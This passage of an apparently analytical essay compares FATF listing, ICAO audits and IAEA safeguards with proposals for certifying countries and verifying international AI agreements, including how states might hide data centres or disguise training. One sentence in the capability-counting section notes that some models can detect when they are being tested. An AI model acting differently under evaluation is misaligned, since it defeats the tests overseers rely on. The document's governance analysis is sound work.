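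Only inspection would have had much chance of preventing the attack, and only if the inspectors had arrived in the right weeks. Companies and governments will also resist inspection more than any other method, because inspectors might learn their secrets. An organisation could limit inspections to the few places where companies test the most dangerous models. For Barbados, which has no frontier developers, a short report would usually be enough.

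### Reviews with a public list

FATF relies mainly on peer review. About every ten years, a team of experts checks whether a country's laws on money laundering and terrorist financing meet FATF's standards, visits the country and drafts a report. The team also rates how well the laws work, using 11 outcomes. FATF's members discuss the report before publishing it.

A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve. If it does not improve enough but promises to cooperate, FATF puts it on a public "grey list". FATF can put countries that do not cooperate on a blacklist, and may ask its members to restrict business with them. In February 2021 the blacklist contained only Iran and North Korea, while the grey list had 19 entries, including Barbados.

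FATF cannot fine a country, and its standards are not legally binding. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that FATF's list of non-compliant countries works because banks enforce it. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen risky customers, so banks use the list as a simple way to identify risky countries. Customers in a listed country face delays, higher costs or closed accounts. Local banks lose business and press their government to change the law.

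Morse gave figures for this in a talk at UCLA's Burkle Center. In 2009, about 20% of the countries that FATF never listed had strong laws against terrorist financing, and none of the countries it later listed did. Five years after listing, almost all the listed countries had such laws, compared with about 25% of unlisted ones. The countries that depended most on cross-border banking changed their laws fastest. Such a large reversal is hard to explain without the list, although FATF did not choose countries at random and those with the worst laws had the most to fix.

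It is less certain that money really leaves. Three studies give quite different estimates:

| Study | Countries and method | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015; compares bank lending to each country before and after listing | Lending from foreign banks falls by about 15% |
| Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* | 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017; an algorithm selects which other influences on investment to allow for | Capital inflows fall by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
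| Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* | Several sets of financial data; uses a similar method and also compares flows just before and just after publication of the list | Inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

A country with an economy of $8 billion a year, or $2 billion a quarter, would lose about $150 million of inflows in a quarter by Kida and Paetzold's estimate, and $26 million to $52 million by the newest estimate. Kida and Paetzold found falls of roughly similar size in direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

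Morse's result is the least secure, because gaps in the data left only ten listed countries in the main analysis. When all 47 are included, the fall shrinks to 2% or 3% and could be due to chance. Banks also have better information than FATF's list, since they can buy risk profiles of individual customers. The list may still change laws if ministers merely believe it will hurt their economies.

### Complying on paper

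A country can pass a strong law and then do little to enforce it. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that FATF listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that still have economic costs. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers with obvious warning signs and contacted banks around the world. Many banks were willing to serve them, and some of the worst offenders were in the rich countries that lead FATF.

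We also don't know how much money laundering the new laws have prevented, because there are no good data on it. Terrorist attacks are easier to count. Morse said that countries had fewer and less deadly attacks after adopting comprehensive laws, but that the laws might not be the reason, since governments worried about terrorism also take other precautions.

An AI organisation would face the same problem. A government could copy a template law on testing AI models, create a regulator with three employees and pass a review of its legislation. To find out whether the law worked, reviewers would have to choose some recent models, ask the regulator what it had checked and repeat a few of the tests.

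The AI organisation would also lack FATF's most useful allies, the banks. A bank that ignores the risk of dealing with a certain country may be fined, but a hospital that buys software from a country with lax AI rules usually will not be. Governments would have to create similar pressure, for example by requiring cloud companies to check their customers against the list.

FATF's list also works best on countries that need foreign banks more than those banks need them. Morse pointed out that Germany and Brazil, which FATF had not listed, were slower to adopt comprehensive laws than some listed countries. Banks lose much less money by cutting off a small island than by cutting off Germany. Ordinary people on the island may then struggle to receive money from relatives abroad.

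### Aviation audits and national markets

In aviation, a bad review leads more directly to a penalty. ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. Its staff check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, qualified inspectors and a sound process for licensing pilots and airlines, and whether the authorities deal with the safety problems they find. If an audit reveals a serious danger, ICAO tells the other members.

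ICAO cannot ban a country's airlines, but the countries they fly to can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a foreign government meets ICAO's standards. If the government fails, its airlines cannot add new services to the United States. The FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021 and restored its rating in 2023. Mexican airlines kept their existing American routes, but the ban on new ones gave both the airlines and the government a strong reason to meet the standards.

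Countries under pressure to comply also get help doing so. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses.

ICAO writes the standards and audits every member against them, while each government decides which airlines may land at its airports. This division of work suits governments that will not take orders from an international body. But it gives countries with large markets most of the power. Mexico is hurt when the United States refuses its airlines new routes, but a similar refusal by Barbados would barely affect the United States.

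Officials can also detect foreign aircraft more easily than foreign AI models. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can see which country registered it, but people can use a foreign AI model over the internet, or download it, without any official knowing.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, adapt this arrangement to AI. Their twelve authors include Lewis Ho, who led the 2023 paper on international institutions, and two Microsoft employees. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or models. The scheme would work like this:

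1. A group of governments agrees on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each government puts the standards into its own law. It might require a licence to train a model above a certain size, to run a company that trains such models, or to operate a data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.
3. The organisation checks each country's laws and its ability to enforce them. It certifies the countries that pass.
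4. Certified countries ban imports of products if AI from an uncertified country went into making them.
5. They also stop exporting chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
6. After a transition period, a country has to apply both trade bans to keep its own certificate.

The last step deals with a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each government would usually like the others to bear the cost of punishing an offender. Under this step, a government that keeps trading with the offender risks losing its own certificate, so members who wanted to avoid enforcing the rules would have to organise to change them.

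National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would not have to enter OpenAI or DeepSeek. Barbados could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf instead of building its own expensive agency, but the Barbadian government would still impose any fines.

Trager and colleagues would leave out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. Rules that cover only civilian AI may be easier to agree on, but a government could escape them by moving a dangerous project into a military laboratory.

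The import ban would also be very hard to apply. It was proposed in 2023, and programmers, engineers and drug researchers now use AI so widely that the ban could cover a large share of world trade. Customs officers cannot tell which model was used to design a pump. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, of whom 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. If companies cannot keep prohibited AI tools out of their own offices, governments will struggle to enforce a ban on foreign suppliers. A narrower ban on selling access to uncertified frontier models would be more practical, although people could still download open-weight ones.

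### Could certification work against a frontier state?

Certification could pressure a country that wants foreign chips and customers. It is harder to use against the United States or China, because banning their models would hurt the countries that impose the ban.

Suppose that Country A's AI companies earn $100 billion a year in profit from foreign customers, 40% of it from the certified countries, and that meeting the standards would cost A $30 billion a year. If the certified countries banned A's models, A would lose $40 billion a year, so it should prefer to comply. But if customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit that A's companies make, the certified countries would lose $80 billion a year by enforcing the ban, and A might reasonably doubt that they would enforce it.

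The threat is much more believable if Country B also makes frontier models and already has a certificate. If B's models can replace 90% of what customers lose, the ban costs the certified countries only $8 billion a year. These numbers are invented, but the scheme would probably be better at bringing in the second frontier state than the first. American and Chinese models are so close in performance that either country's models might replace most of what the other supplies.

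The first frontier state would have to join for some other reason, such as to restrain its rival or reassure its own public. It might also demand standards that its companies already met. Even then it could leave, and Trager and colleagues accept that losing one key market could weaken the trade bans or destroy the whole scheme.

Members might also be unwilling to refuse the United States a certificate. An honest audit might find that the American regulator had been lenient with OpenAI, but the members would still have to accept that finding and act on it. They might manage only a smaller step, such as publishing the audit.

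### What nuclear inspectors count

If rivals do not trust each other's regulators, they need a way to check the facts themselves. The IAEA has the most experience of such checks.

A country without nuclear weapons that has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare its nuclear material and keep accounts of it. If a plant starts with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 40 left. Inspectors measure what is there and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. A shortage of 0.1 kilograms may be a measurement error, but a shortage of 10 would be an emergency, because the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

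Accounts of nuclear material are not exact. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of half a per cent is 40 kilograms, enough for five bombs. Inspectors therefore need cameras and frequent checks as well as accounts.

A different weakness became clear in Iraq, where the IAEA had little power to find out whether the government's declaration was complete. The agency had inspected the material Iraq declared and found no sign that any was missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at a site they had been visiting for years.

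In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to accept. It gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. The IAEA also began to consider intelligence from governments. According to Trager and colleagues, it let only a few staff see this intelligence, punished leaks and kept its own ability to judge whether the intelligence was true.

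The treaty does not require these inspections in the countries it recognises as nuclear-armed, which include the United States and China. An AI organisation that copied it closely would inspect the countries that had given up frontier models but exempt the United States and China, whose models matter most. The IAEA's final step, reporting serious violations to the UN Security Council, is also a poor fit because both countries have a veto there.

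### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors. Members declare their weapons and certain chemical plants, and inspectors visit both. Inspectors watched members destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared a false accusation or an inspection in return. Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again, so inspectors had not found or removed everything.

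The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. Negotiations on a system of checks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

A ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because laboratories can use the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons. They can also grow a large quantity of a microbe from a tiny sample, so an accurate inventory may be out of date within days. Dangerous AI models raise the same inventory problem because, unlike plutonium, they can be copied quickly.

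### Why AI capability is harder to count

Plutonium is scarce, takes large facilities to make and cannot be copied the way a computer file can. Inspectors can weigh it and estimate how many bombs it would make.

A model can be copied in minutes. It can also become more dangerous after an inspection if its developer retrains it or gives it better tools. There is no agreed unit for measuring capability. Anyone assessing it has to rely on tests, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

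AI chips are easier to account for, because only a few companies can make the best ones, and a large data centre needs many chips and a great deal of electricity. But inspectors also need to know what the chips have been doing. Counting 10,000 chips in a building does not show whether they are training a dangerous model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

### Six ways to verify an AI agreement

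Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how governments could find this out, drawing on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Like nuclear inspectors, they separate checking what a country declares from searching for what it hides. Someone has to verify four claims:

- The declared models and their outputs were produced in the way the developer described.
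- Those models have the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
- The chips in known data centres did nothing important beyond what the developer declared.
- There are no large hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

A member that wants to cheat will lie about the claim that is easiest to fake. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a lie about each of the first three claims but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A careful cheat will build a hidden data centre, so the system will catch it only 20% of the time.

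Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check all four claims:

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of the work they do | Rivals may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
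| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors repeat samples of the declared work and check whether it explains the electricity used | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
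| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

As with OpenAI's safeguards, combining methods helps less if they fail for the same reason. For example, whistleblowing and interviews could both fail if only twenty trusted people knew about a project.

This research covers only computing work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. It could help check compliance with a rule on training frontier models, but it would not help detect a criminal running a downloaded model on a few computers. It also does not show whether the rule makes anyone safer.

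### What governments could use now

The methods that depend on people are closest to ready. Governments could protect whistleblowers and agree on interviews without waiting for new technology, and they already spy on each other. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to evade the methods based on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

An agreement can easily call for whistleblowing, but making it safe is harder. An engineer who reveals a secret government project in China or the United States could go to prison. The agreement would need to protect people who privately report narrowly defined violations to the organisation, and each government would have to trust that these people were not handing over other secrets.

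*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long. Electricity meters can reveal that a site is running many chips. Software can distinguish AI training from other work, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests.

Even with that accuracy, most of the jobs the software flags could be false alarms if few jobs are AI training. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, 20 of which are AI training, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 19 training jobs and 49 others, so inspectors would need to investigate 68 jobs to find the 19. No one has systematically tested the software against developers who deliberately disguise their training.

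The mechanisms that would help most with a treaty are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters that count computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the meters would become common enough sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and some of them might leave the meters out.

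Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle. Inspectors can use a broken seal to decide where to look, though it does not prove that anyone stole plutonium.

As algorithms become more efficient, chip counts become less useful, just as computation thresholds do. A developer would need fewer chips each year to train a dangerous model, and could eventually do it in a data centre too small to need a licence. Even with a perfect count of chips, inspectors could not tell that one laboratory had found a much better training method.

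Secrecy also limits verification, because inspectors may need a model's weights, code and data to confirm that a developer tested the right model. One option is to analyse this material inside a small, sealed computer system that both sides have examined, and release only the result. Governments could try this now on an old model, since little would be lost if it leaked.

Some devices that monitor chips could also shut them down. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown, so that no single government could use a safety agreement to switch off a rival's data centres.

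For the next few years, an agreement between the United States and China would have to rely mostly on declared data centres, staff reports, electricity records and intelligence. These might reveal a very large training project that broke the rules, but would probably not reveal a small one or prove that a laboratory had followed every step of a safety test. The two governments should start with rules that would be hard to break secretly, such as a duty to declare every data centre above a certain size.

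### Reasons to join that are not threats

Checks and penalties are easier to accept if membership also brings benefits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries without nuclear weapons. An AI organisation could offer access to advanced models, computing power and technical help.

Access to computing power would attract many governments. According to figures Gomes cites, China and the United States together have 49 cloud regions with the chips used for AI, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Gomes argues that subsidised access to a monitored cloud would also keep more users on a service where misuse could be noticed.

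However, recipients can misuse the help they are given. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Similarly, if the organisation gave a government a powerful model's weights, that government's spies could use them to attack hospitals. The organisation could reduce this danger by instead offering access to the model over the internet, which it could withdraw if a member broke the rules. Members may see this as a new kind of dependence, so the organisation should state in advance what would end their access and let them appeal.

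Technical help carries less risk. Specialists who teach Barbadian hospitals to detect intruders make them safer from both criminals and runaway AI agents. The organisation could also help Barbados write its incident reports, since a small ministry with nothing to hide may still miss a deadline for lack of staff.

None of this would tempt the United States or China, which already have the models and computing power. But China wants more advanced American chips, and American companies want to sell them. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could verify how buyers used its chips, it could replace some bans on whole countries with narrower limits. China might accept monitoring devices in some data centres in return for better chips, and the United States would gain revenue and information.

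Either government could still refuse. China might suspect that the devices contained American spyware, and the United States might fear that Chinese engineers would learn to disable them. The two countries could test those fears at a fairly low cost by running a trial in one data centre each, using devices that engineers from both sides had taken apart and examined. The deal would also leave out data centres that used Chinese chips.
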